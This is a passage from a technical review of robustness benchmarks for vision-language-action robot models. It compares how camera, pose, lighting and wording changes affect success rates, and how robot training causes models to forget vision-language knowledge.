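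| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 |

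Fei and colleagues call the starting-pose column "Robot". The change gives the arm different joint angles before it starts but keeps the same arm and gripper, so it doesn't test a new embodiment. The label has caused confusion, and later papers sometimes describe the change as a new embodiment.

Moving the camera lowers success rates by an average of 62 percentage points, and changing the robot's starting pose lowers them by 60. The average drop is 40 points for noise, about 30 each for layout and light, 25 for wording and 23 for background. The effect of light varies widely between models. New light reduces OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 97.1% to 85.8%. A new starting pose reduces OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 37.2%.

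The wrist camera accounts for part of this difference. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one, and it lost 27.1 points under new light, compared with 11.3 for the version with the camera. With a moved camera it lost 78.5 points instead of 37.4, which makes sense because the test moves only the scene camera. The wrist camera did not reduce the loss from a new starting pose. OpenVLA lost 72.1 points under new light, far more than OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera, so the rest of the training must matter too.

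The ranking also depends on how large the researchers made each change. Smaller camera movements and harsher light could produce a different order. A 60-degree camera swing around the table and a shift to reddish light can't be measured on a common scale. For the starting pose, Fei and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 without a unit. If the unit is radians, a joint would turn by about 6 to 29 degrees. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they call the changes modest, which fits a 2-degree turn of the camera better than a 75-degree one.

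### Black frames, blank instructions and swapped targets

Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to find out why some models performed so well under new lighting. When every image was black, success rates fell to nearly zero. When only the scene camera's images were black, three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks, so the wrist camera alone provides enough information for many tasks.

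Fei and colleagues conclude that light hardly affects the cues in the wrist view. The black frames can't show that, because the same lamp lights what the wrist camera sees, and the team didn't test the wrist view alone under new light. The comparison of OpenVLA-OFT with and without a wrist camera is better evidence that the camera helps.

The team also replaced the instruction with an empty one. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object suite and clearly worse only on the suite of long tasks. It could evidently infer most tasks from the image, probably because most training scenes came with only one task. Rewording the instruction doesn't affect a model that doesn't use it, so a small loss in the wording column doesn't prove good language understanding.

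In some tasks, however, the models do respond to the wording of instructions. Tasks in the goal suite differ more in what the robot has to do than in what is on the table. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 53.2% in that suite, compared with 99.0% in the object suite.

Changing the target object in the instruction gave the clearest result, with success falling to nearly zero. For example, a robot whose original task was to pick up the alphabet soup was told to pick up the tomato sauce in the same scene, and it succeeded only if it picked up the sauce. In nearly all the recordings that Fei and colleagues examined, the arm still carried out the original task, often competently.

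Moving the target also sharply reduced success for five of the models, although adding distracting objects had little effect on them. These models may have learned to reach for a location rather than an object.

### Two changes at once

In a real kitchen, several conditions can change at once, such as when the lamp is dim and somebody has bumped the camera. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT under six of the changes, excluding wording, and under every pair of those six, with 2,000 trials for each condition.

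For two changes $i$ and $j$, let $s_{11}$ be the success rate with both, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with only one of them, and $s_{00}$ the rate with neither. If all four conditions have equally many trials, the share of all successes that occurred under both changes is

$$p_{11}=\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11}}$$

and the other three shares have the same form. Let $D_i$ be 1 in trials with change $i$ and 0 in the others, and $D_j$ likewise. Fei and colleagues measure the covariance of $D_i$ and $D_j$ among successful trials:

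$$\Delta_{ij}=p_{11}-(p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11})=\frac{s_{00}\,s_{11}-s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11})^2}$$

The right-hand form follows because the four shares add up to 1. It is negative when $s_{11}$ is smaller than $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the success rate we would expect if each change independently removed its usual fraction of successes.

Take light and camera. In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT completed 82.1% of the tasks under new light and 57.3% with a moved camera. With its usual 97.1% as the unchanged rate, it kept 84.6% of its successes under new light and 59.0% with the moved camera. Independent damage would therefore leave

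$$0.971\times0.846\times0.590\approx0.484$$

or 48.4%. The robot actually completed 39.65%, and the covariance is about −0.011. If the same difficult tasks had simply failed under both changes, the joint rate would have been higher than 48.4%, not lower, so the changes make each other worse.

The same calculation gives a shortfall for all 15 pairs. The largest is for background and camera, where the expected rate is 50.6% and the actual rate is 37.7%. By Fei and colleagues' significance test, 12 of the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, and the three exceptions all involve light. A developer who tests one change at a time and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate performance under combined changes.

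### Newer models on the same changes

The ten models in the first test date from 2025 or earlier. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, under the same seven changes. All six completed between 96.5% and 98.1% of the unchanged tasks. The table compares the average losses in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

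| Change | Ten older models | Six newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| Starting pose | 60.1 | 37.1 |
| Noise | 39.8 | 15.0 |
| Layout | 29.7 | 17.4 |
| Light | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Wording | 25.3 | 13.1 |
| Background | 23.1 | 9.7 |

The newer models did better even though they were tested on a slightly harder selection of 10,030 tasks. Fei and colleagues had excluded tasks that all or most of their models could solve. Lighting changes now barely affect performance in this simulator, while changes to the camera and starting pose still reduce it most. Wang and colleagues consider that only three of the six models' runs fully followed the official procedures, but those three models (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM) also had their worst results with a moved camera and a new starting pose.

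The effect of each change varies a lot between models. GR00T N1.7 scored 38.4% from a new starting pose and 64.4% with a moved camera, while FastWAM scored 72.0% and 44.7%. Wang and colleagues describe the starting-pose test as one of "robot appearance or embodiment", but it uses a familiar robot in unfamiliar poses, so GR00T N1.7's low score doesn't show a weakness with unfamiliar robots.

The ranking of wording changes depends on which test's rewritten instructions are used. Wang and colleagues also used LIBERO-Para, a separate test that paraphrases each instruction without changing its meaning. Average success was 70.9% on LIBERO-Para, compared with 84.3% on the rewritten instructions in LIBERO-Plus. By the LIBERO-Para measure, rewording lowers success by 26.6 points and moves up to third place. FastWAM fell 45.4 points to 51.2%, even though its score on the unchanged tasks was typical.

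### Right object, wrong movement

A robot's success rate is $g\times m$ if it goes for the right object and place with probability $g$, its movement then succeeds with probability $m$, and going for the wrong target always means failure. OpenVLA-OFT's 37.2% success rate from a new starting pose could therefore mean that it always chose the right target but moved correctly only 37.2% of the time, or that it moved as well as before but chose the right target only 38.3% of the time.

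When the targets were swapped, the arm moved well but went to the wrong object, so the error was clearly in choosing the target rather than in movement. The source of the error is unclear when the camera is moved. Based on recordings, Fei and colleagues attributed failures under camera, light and noise changes to inaccurate localisation of the target, and failures from new starting poses to errors in the path. But a gripper that closes five centimetres beside a bowl looks the same on a recording whether the model misjudged the bowl's position in the image or converted a correct position into the wrong movement.

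In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested w2VLA, a model that receives the location of the object and the skill to perform as two separate signals. Normally, a frozen, CLIP-like model compares the object's name with each image patch to produce a heat map of the location. Some of LIBERO's simulated objects don't look like their names (the cream cheese is a plain blue box), so for this test the team took the objects' outlines directly from the simulator. The policy therefore always received the correct location in the image.

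| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| w2VLA, given true locations | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 88.6 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 67.3 |
| OTTER | 77.2 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 20.6 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 52.3 |

w2VLA lost 78.8 points when the camera moved, although it still knew exactly which patches showed the object. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that the policy had learned which movement goes with each place in the image, and that this rule holds only for the camera position used in training. Starting pose and layout cost it another 28.7 and 21.3 points, again with the correct location supplied.

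This shows that correct grounding isn't enough, but not how much of π0.5's 25-point loss has the same cause. w2VLA has only 56 million trainable parameters and was trained to move using LIBERO alone, whereas π0.5 was pretrained on large amounts of robot data. w2VLA's small loss under new lighting also provides little evidence about alignment, because its outlines come from the simulator and lighting doesn't affect them. Its perfect score on reworded instructions is built in, because a planner converts each one back into the same command.

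OTTER also keeps its CLIP-like model frozen, but it has to process the rewritten instructions itself. It lost 56.6 points when the wording changed, twice as much as with any other change. A pretrained link between pictures and words doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow instructions with unfamiliar wording.

Tsagkas and colleagues also tested whether robots can apply a known skill to a different object. They trained each model on two pairings, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back, with 16 demonstrations of each, then told it to rotate the banana. π0.5 and OTTER usually matched the noun but not the verb, going to the banana but moving it back. With points given for choosing the right object, using the right skill and completing the task, they averaged 38.2% and 30.6%, against 91.7% for w2VLA.

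### Changes while the task is under way

All these tests alter the scene before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 22 such changes and adds 20 that occur while the robot is working. For example, the target may move as the gripper approaches, a camera may shift or drop out, or the arm may repeat an old command. The paper tested 17 models on eight tasks. Changes during the task lowered success by 26.5 points on average, and by at least 16.7 points for every model.

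The published scores for single changes allow a rough ranking:

| Change | When it occurs | Average success of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.5% |
| Light or camera exposure | During the task | 88.6% |
| Wording | Before | 87.0% |
| Starting pose | Before | 64.9% |
| Camera position | During the task | 43.7% |
| Camera position | Before | 19.4% |
| Position of the target | During the task | 19.0% |
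| Delay or different control timing | Before | 10.1% |

The change in this table that reduces task completion most is delaying the robot's reactions or altering how often it acts and plans. Under this change, 15 of the 17 models completed at most 5% of the tasks. Poor vision-language alignment is very unlikely to be the reason, because the objects, cameras and instruction stayed the same.

Camera changes look worse here than in LIBERO-Plus. π0.5, which completed about 70% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with a moved camera, failed every trial with a displaced one. The value of a wrist camera also reverses:

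| Model | Moved camera in LIBERO-Plus | Displaced camera in LIBERO-Pro2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.7% | 15.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 16.8% | 65.0% |

A wrist camera helps as long as it isn't disturbed. *LIBERO-Plus* moves only the scene camera, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* varies which camera is affected from case to case and sometimes shifts the cameras relative to each other, which is probably why the extra camera hurt performance there.

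For five of the models, the developers also froze the camera image just before each change and kept it frozen for a while. When the camera moved, π0.5 completed 38.8% of the tasks with the frozen image and 16.3% with live images. FastWAM, Cosmos Policy and a fourth model also did better with the frozen image; only OpenVLA-OFT did worse. This pattern would be expected if the four that improved had tied their movements to places in the image, because the frozen image still showed the scene from the familiar camera position.

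The results for combined changes need more caution. Five models had success rates of about 70% or more with either a tighter opening for the object or a new object colour, but all five fell to between 9.2% and 12.9% with both. Those rates are all close to one in eight, and the test has eight tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them practically impossible. In that case, the low rates would be weak evidence about the models.

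### How far training on altered scenes carries over

A model that fails only because it has never seen images from a moved camera should improve when trained on them. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes, kept over 20,000 successful replays and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate from a new starting pose, which the extra data didn't include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

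The camera angles in this training were only 5 degrees away from those in the test, and the gain didn't carry over to *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Across all the changes made there before the task, a model with this training averaged 59.2%, compared with 59.3% without it. With a displaced camera, it completed 9.6% of tasks, compared with 13.8% without the training. The model had apparently learned the particular changes in LIBERO-Plus rather than how to handle a moved camera in general.

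In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize tests like LIBERO-Plus for mostly changing one thing at a time and reusing LIBERO's very similar demonstrations. They recorded 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks and trained five models on them. They then tested the models on five levels, each adding another change to those in the previous level.

| Level | What it adds | Average of five models | π0.5 |
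|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slightly different object positions | 39.4% | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger differences in position | 29.6% | 53.2% |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and unfamiliar objects | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2% | 18.0% |

The scores are low partly because a robot had to finish within 1.1 times the average human time. Rewording lowered scores by only 3.3 points, the smallest drop, but the models had few successes left by level 5. It removed 28% of those, slightly more than the 25% lost to the larger differences in position at level 2.

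Level 4 gives some direct evidence about alignment. π0.5 completed 28.9% of the tasks with similar-looking objects near the target, but 7.2% of those where the target was a kind of object missing from the robot training data. The VLM inside π0.5 was probably trained on web images of many of these objects, so what it learned about them doesn't fully carry over to the robot's movements. But an unfamiliar shape can also be harder to grip, and the success rate doesn't separate these two causes.

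An OpenVLA-OFT model trained instead on the LIBERO-Plus data scored 0.9% at level 1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the training demonstrations. They may well be right, but the model also had no training on the new tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

### How well simulation predicts real robots

All these rankings come from LIBERO or benchmarks derived from it, which share a simulator and many tasks. The supplement to the 2026 version of *LIBERO-Plus* reports a small test of a real robot arm picking up cookies.

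| Change | Average success | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | |
| Background | 26.7% | 40.0 |
| Camera | 26.7% | 40.0 |
| Layout | 33.3% | 33.4 |
| Noise | 33.3% | 33.4 |
| Starting pose | 40.0% | 26.7 |
| Wording | 46.7% | 20.0 |

Camera changes are again among the most damaging. Background changes, which were among the least damaging in simulation, now share first place, and starting pose has dropped to fifth. The team attributes the smaller effect of starting pose to varied training data. However, every score at a given strength of change is a multiple of 20%, which suggests five attempts at each of three strengths. If so, the difference between camera and starting pose is two attempts out of 15, and the order could easily change in a repeat. The team didn't vary the light, so the most reassuring simulated result wasn't tested here.

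Tsagkas and colleagues separated perception from movement on a real arm. They put three to five distracting objects on the table and let w2VLA find the target with its own heat map. The map still marked the right object clearly, and the robot performed the requested skill in every attempt. But the share of attempts in which it handled the target properly fell from 100% to 66.7% because the gripper missed, sometimes closing in mid-air. The failures came from movement rather than perception, though the test included only six attempts per pairing of skill and object.

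## From answering questions to moving a robot

The largest change of task format happens before the robot is deployed, when developers train a vision-language model that answers in text to output motor commands instead. They train its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned about objects such as carrots and plates, on recordings of robot movements, usually without checking whether it can still answer questions about those objects.

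Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during such training catastrophic forgetting. They disagree about how much robot models forget, partly because they measure different things. A robot that puts a carrot on the wrong sign may have forgotten what the sign means, or it may still recognise the sign and fail to use that knowledge when it moves.

### Three ways of writing a movement

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. OpenVLA's developers used tokens from the same vocabulary to represent movements. They divided each part of a movement, such as the distance the gripper travels forwards, into small steps and gave each step a token that the VLM hardly ever used. One of these tokens, for example, then stands for "4 centimetres forwards".

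The model's earlier training makes these new meanings harder to learn. For each token, the training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a VLM gives an ordinary word a probability of 1 in 10 and a rare token a probability of 1 in a million (figures invented for illustration), the penalties are 2.3 and 13.8. Making the rare token likely takes a much larger change to the weights, and ordinary words depend on many of the same weights. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, tested Gemma 3 before any robot training and found that it gave far higher probabilities to movements written in plain words than to the same movements written in rare tokens. *VLA-0* (2025) also notes that fine control can need thousands of steps, and a text vocabulary has few tokens to spare for them.

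π0 and the GR00T models leave the vocabulary alone and attach a separate action module, which outputs continuous numbers quickly. But the module starts with random weights. Its early errors mostly reflect its own lack of training, and if they also update the VLM, they change weights that were working well. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), the clearest controlled evidence comes from Knowledge Insulation, a method that keeps the module's errors away from the VLM, as in π0.7, and mixes image-and-text data into the training. Robots trained this way learned faster and generalised better.

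The third option is to write the movement as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". The VLM has already learned these words and, to some extent, that 4.2 is more than 3. *VLA-0* prompts a VLM to write out the numbers and changes nothing in its design. *ICI-VLA* (2026) describes this option as less explored than the other two. The main drawback of using text is speed, since the model has to write each movement one token at a time.

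### The same scene as a question and as a task

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) introduces VL-Think, a test of what OpenVLA kept from Prismatic, the VLM it started from. Each simulated scene contains a carrot and several flat boards, each showing a picture. The robot has to put the carrot on the board whose picture the instruction names, for example the yield sign. The carrot always lies where the arm can grasp it reliably, and the movement is much the same in every task.

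The VLM receives the first image of the same scene and answers in text whether the yield sign is visible and, if so, whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. An answer counts only if both parts are correct.

| What the boards show | Prismatic, answering in text | OpenVLA, moving the carrot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% | −2 |
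| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% | −7 |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% | −19 |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% | −21 |
| Weather symbols | 62% | 32% | −30 |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% | −38 |

Poor motor control can't explain the low scores, because the same arm succeeded 69% of the time when the boards differed in colour. If each of the three positions held a board, random choice would succeed about 33% of the time, so OpenVLA did no better than guessing on five of the eight kinds of picture.

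Kachaev and colleagues think colour survived because it is useful for control and appears in robot data. An instruction such as "put the carrot on the yellow plate" can train the model to tell yellow from green, whereas hardly any demonstration requires it to recognise a laundry symbol. Often the model can complete a task without the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy given no instructions completed 44.6% of its tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them.

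In VL-Think, however, OpenVLA has had robot training and has to answer by moving a robot arm, unlike Prismatic. The differences between their results therefore reflect both knowledge that OpenVLA has forgotten and knowledge that it still has but can't turn into a movement.

A larger test from an overlapping team helps to separate the two. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,720 questions from existing VLM tests into tasks for a simulated arm. In this test, called Act2Answer, the robot answers by putting a cube on one of two pictures. Each pair appears twice with the sides swapped, and a random choice is right 50% of the time.

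Every robot model with published scores got between 82% and 91% on colour. On most other subjects, including emotions, clock times and counting, nearly all of them scored close to 50%. The exception was Magma, whose developers had mixed images and text into its robot training. It scored 94% on celebrities, 88% on public information signs and 80% on traffic signs. Mixing in such data evidently isn't enough, because InternVLA-M1 was also trained this way and scored 52%, 54% and 53% on the same three subjects.

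The team then tested whether the models' internal activity contained the answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes only one layer's activity as input, to predict which picture was correct. For π0, the best layer in the VLM gave 65% and the best layer in the action module 55%. For Magma, the figures were 75% and 73%. All of these are slightly too high because each comes from the best of many layers, but the contrast between the models is large. Some of the relevant information was still present in π0's VLM, but most of it did not reach the action module.

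*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) used emojis for the same purpose, since VLMs are trained on millions of them and robot datasets contain none. It found that current training methods transfer this knowledge poorly.

### Tying the visual features to a teacher

If robot training pulls a model's visual features away from useful ones, an extra term in the loss could hold them in place. Kachaev and colleagues took a vision model called C-RADIOv3, froze it and used it as a teacher. For each of the $k$ patches of an image, let $z_j$ be the teacher's features and $h_j$ the features in a middle layer of OpenVLA. A fixed network $P$ converts $h_j$ to the same length as $z_j$. Training then minimises

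$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(P(h_j),z_j\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the movements. The second falls as OpenVLA's features come to point in the same direction as the teacher's, and $\lambda$ weights this term. A value of 0.2 worked best. When the researchers trained $P$ instead of keeping it fixed, average success on one group of tests fell from 61% to 54%. They suspect that training changed $P$ to match the teacher's features, which lowered the loss without improving OpenVLA's own features.

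They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, with and without the extra term, and tested both versions in 13 altered conditions. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Kind of change | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, extra objects or reworded instructions | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| New textures, backgrounds or image noise | 66.0% | 72.4% |
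| New positions, or an object that moves during the task | 33.3% | 38.7% |

The teacher helped in 12 of the 13 conditions. In the other, where the object moves during the task, success fell from 23% to 20%.

The results on VL-Think were much more limited. The score for colours rose from 69% to 82% and for shapes from 40% to 48%, but the other six scores changed by at most 6 points, and some fell. Kachaev and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform set of demonstrations. The teacher may also be a cause, because it supplies visual features without any words. Those features can help OpenVLA distinguish two laundry symbols, but they don't indicate which one means "do not bleach".

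Aligning the language model's middle layers with the teacher worked better than aligning OpenVLA's image encoder with it (61% against 55% on the first group of tests). The researchers conclude that most of the damage occurs where the model combines images and words, rather than in the encoder.

### Movements as text

Hancock and colleagues tried to prevent the damage instead. Their method, VLM2VLA, writes movements in plain words and changes the weights as little as possible through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each of the model's large tables of weights, $W$, and learns a correction made from two thin tables:

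$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the correction can change $W$ in only 16 independent directions, and $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as $W$.

The team used Gemini 2.5 to rewrite recordings of a real robot arm as text. A recording becomes a series of subtasks ("move to the carrot"), each with a rough plan ("mostly down and slightly right") and a list of distances. With $o$ for the image, $L$ for the instruction, $l$ for the subtask, $m$ for the plan and $a$ for the distances, the model learns

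$$p(a,m,l\mid o,L)=p(l\mid o,L)\;p(m\mid l,o)\;p(a\mid m,l,o)$$

so it decides what to do, then roughly where to go, then exactly how far. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on this text. For comparison, they trained a second version in the same way on the same data but replaced the digits in the movements with rare tokens.

| Model | University-level questions | Text in photographs | Documents | Charts | Everyday scenes |
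|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 35.0 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 30.8 |
| OpenVLA, built on Prismatic | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 46.0 | 68.9 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| VLM2VLA, built on Gemma 3 | 42.7 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 58.3 | 43.3 |
| VLM2VLA with rare tokens | 45.9 | 64.2 | 74.6 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| π0.5 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of Gemma 3's score on each of the 12 tests. But the version with rare tokens did about as well on most of them, so LoRA must be the main reason, as Hancock and colleagues acknowledge. LoRA doesn't prevent all damage, though. Kachaev and colleagues used it in all their fine-tuning, and without the teacher, the accuracy of a classifier that used OpenVLA's visual features still fell from 79.9% to 77.5%.

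Expressing actions in words rather than rare tokens made more difference to the robot's performance. Hancock and colleagues ran over 800 trials with a real arm in a toy kitchen. OpenVLA, which had trained on far more robot data, did best at picking up a carrot and at putting it on a plate. VLM2VLA did better when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, and when the robot had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, the Pokémon character. It succeeded at that last task in 60% of 30 attempts, against 30% for the version with rare tokens. Both versions had kept their general knowledge, but the one that expressed movements in plain words could evidently use it better.

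The comparison with OpenVLA is less informative because VLM2VLA started from a larger and better VLM and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check after each step whether to try again.

VLM2VLA gives up a lot of control in return. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to write one movement, about 50 times as long as the fast version of GR00T 2 needs. The arm can move in any direction but can't rotate its gripper, which rules out pouring or turning a key. The team also trained the model for only one kind of arm.

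A more common way to preserve knowledge is to keep training the model on ordinary questions while it learns to control a robot, but results vary. π0.5 was trained this way and still did badly on the question tests. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a VLM trained on a mixture of robot data and questions dropped from 58.6% to 53.1% on university-level questions and from 82.2% to 81.6% on questions about flat images. Its scores fell early in training and then partly recovered.

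### Smaller changes of format

Some of OpenVLA's zeros probably reflect the form of its answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Several of the 12 tests are multiple choice, and guessing alone would get some of those questions right. On one multiple-choice test, OpenVLA scored 0 in English and 43.0 in Chinese, compared with 66.2 and 55.7 for Prismatic. OpenVLA is unlikely to have lost all the relevant knowledge in English while keeping most of it in Chinese. More likely, it had stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise.

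PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, shows a similar problem without any robot training. When Kachaev and colleagues gave it the Act2Answer scenes as text questions, it scored between 47% and 53% on each of the 12 subjects, including colour. π0, which answered by moving the cube, scored 86% on colour. It seems more likely that PaliGemma could already see colours but handled this type of question badly, though robot training may have taught π0 something about them. A VLM's text score is therefore an unreliable measure of the abilities it could lose in robot training.

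Captioning and question answering don't decline together either. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) compared PaliGemma with two robot models built on it, scoring captions by their overlap with human-written ones.

| Model | Caption overlap | Share of PaliGemma's score | Correct answers to questions | Share of PaliGemma's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 33.6 | | 53.8% | |
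| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 4% | 9.9% | 18% |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 28% | 8.2% | 15% |

π0-FAST lost more of its captioning and π0.5 lost more of its question answering. π0-FAST uses the same part of the model for movements and text, which may be why it could barely produce a caption. π0.5 often still named the right things, such as a pan or a robot, but no longer formed sentences around them.

Pointing is closer to movement, because the answer is a place in the image. Training a VLM to point at objects before training it to move a robot might therefore make it better at controlling the robot. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their common policy.

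### Practising on questions about robots

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL seven kinds of extra training, including pointing, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. The model got about 20% better at pointing and 60% better at the questions about recordings. But all the resulting policies did slightly worse than the original VLM at controlling a robot in a simulator called Calvin. The policy that came closest had been trained on a mixture containing many general questions.

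How well general ability predicted robot control depended on the simulator. In Calvin, VLMs with better question-answering scores tended to control robots better, but the other two simulators showed no clear relationship. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine base models at 1.7 billion parameters, came last in Calvin but first in SimplerEnv, with 60.4%. A Qwen3-VL model with about 18 times as many parameters was among the best in Calvin but came last in SimplerEnv, with 44.8%. Each SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 trials, so small differences between models mean little, but Kosmos-2 succeeded in 15 more trials than the Qwen3-VL model.

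Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* that fine-tuning a vision-language model before training it to control robots can help under some conditions. They gave Qwen3-VL one kind of fine-tuning at a time, using LoRA, and then trained it to control robots in three simulated settings. The hardest, RoboCasa, uses a two-armed humanoid robot.

| Practice before robot training | LIBERO-10 | SimplerEnv | RoboCasa |
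|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 45.8% | 49.5% |
| Locating objects and places | 95.6% | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Describing the hand or gripper and what it can reach | 95.3% | 43.2% | 49.9% |
| Order of events in videos | 96.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Planning | 95.2% | 37.8% | 47.5% |
| No practice and no VLM training at all | 66.6% | 19.4% | 20.3% |

Almost every kind of practice improved results on LIBERO-10, but almost none did in SimplerEnv. Practice at locating things, which includes pointing, helped most consistently. Combining it with questions about the robot's hand raised the RoboCasa score to 51.5%, but adding more subjects lowered it. These effects are small compared with that of starting from a VLM, which added at least 25 points in every setting.

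How the practice changes the weights may explain why the two teams disagree. When Lin and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, practice in locating things lowered the LIBERO-10 score to 90.5% and the RoboCasa score to 45.0%, both below the scores of the VLM with no practice. The model had learned the practice questions better but lost more of its general ability. Practice on robot recordings helped more than practice on questions. The RoboCasa score reached 55.2% after LoRA training on the two best kinds of question and then on recordings.

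### Why the vision encoder has to change

Freezing the vision encoder to keep robot training from damaging what a VLM knows usually fails. Zhang and colleagues trained three VLMs to control robots with the encoder either frozen or trainable. Calvin scores are the average number of tasks completed out of five.

| VLM | Calvin, encoder free | Calvin, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder free | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
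|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 3.86 | 2.86 | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 2.82 | 46.8% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 0.50 | 55.3% | 13.3% |

Having fewer weights to train doesn't fully explain the loss. With its encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the smaller model has in total, yet it did much worse than the smaller model. Kachaev and colleagues saw an even larger drop when they froze OpenVLA's encoder, with success rates between 1% and 5% in all 13 conditions.

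Freezing the word embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies in vision rather than language. The comparison is uneven, though, because the rest of the language model could still change during training.

A second experiment supports their conclusion better. Web photographs look unlike simulated tables, so the team tested whether the encoder only needs to get used to the simulator. They first trained Qwen3-VL to predict movements from photographs of a real robot, then froze the encoder and trained the rest of the policy as usual. Success in SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder could change in the first stage, but only to 28.0% when just the language model could. Since the first stage contained no simulated images, the encoder must have gained something other than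 familiarity with the simulator. Zhang and colleagues argue that features suited to answering questions lack the fine detail needed to control a gripper.

The policy still did better, at 56.3%, when the encoder had no such preparation but could change during robot training. Some designs, such as NEO-VLA, work with frozen parts. For most current models, however, a developer who wants good control has to let the encoder change, and so needs another way to protect the model's existing knowledge.

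### What "resistant to forgetting" means

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict much of this. In its main experiment, π0 and GR00T N1.5 learned ten LIBERO tasks one after another. During each new task they also trained on 1,000 stored samples from every earlier one, about 20% of the original data. Let $s_{i,k}$ be the success rate on task $i$ after the robot has learned task $k$. With $K$ tasks, the forgetting of task $i$ is

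$$F_i=\frac{1}{K-i}\sum_{k=i+1}^{K}\big(s_{i,i}-s_{i,k}\big)$$

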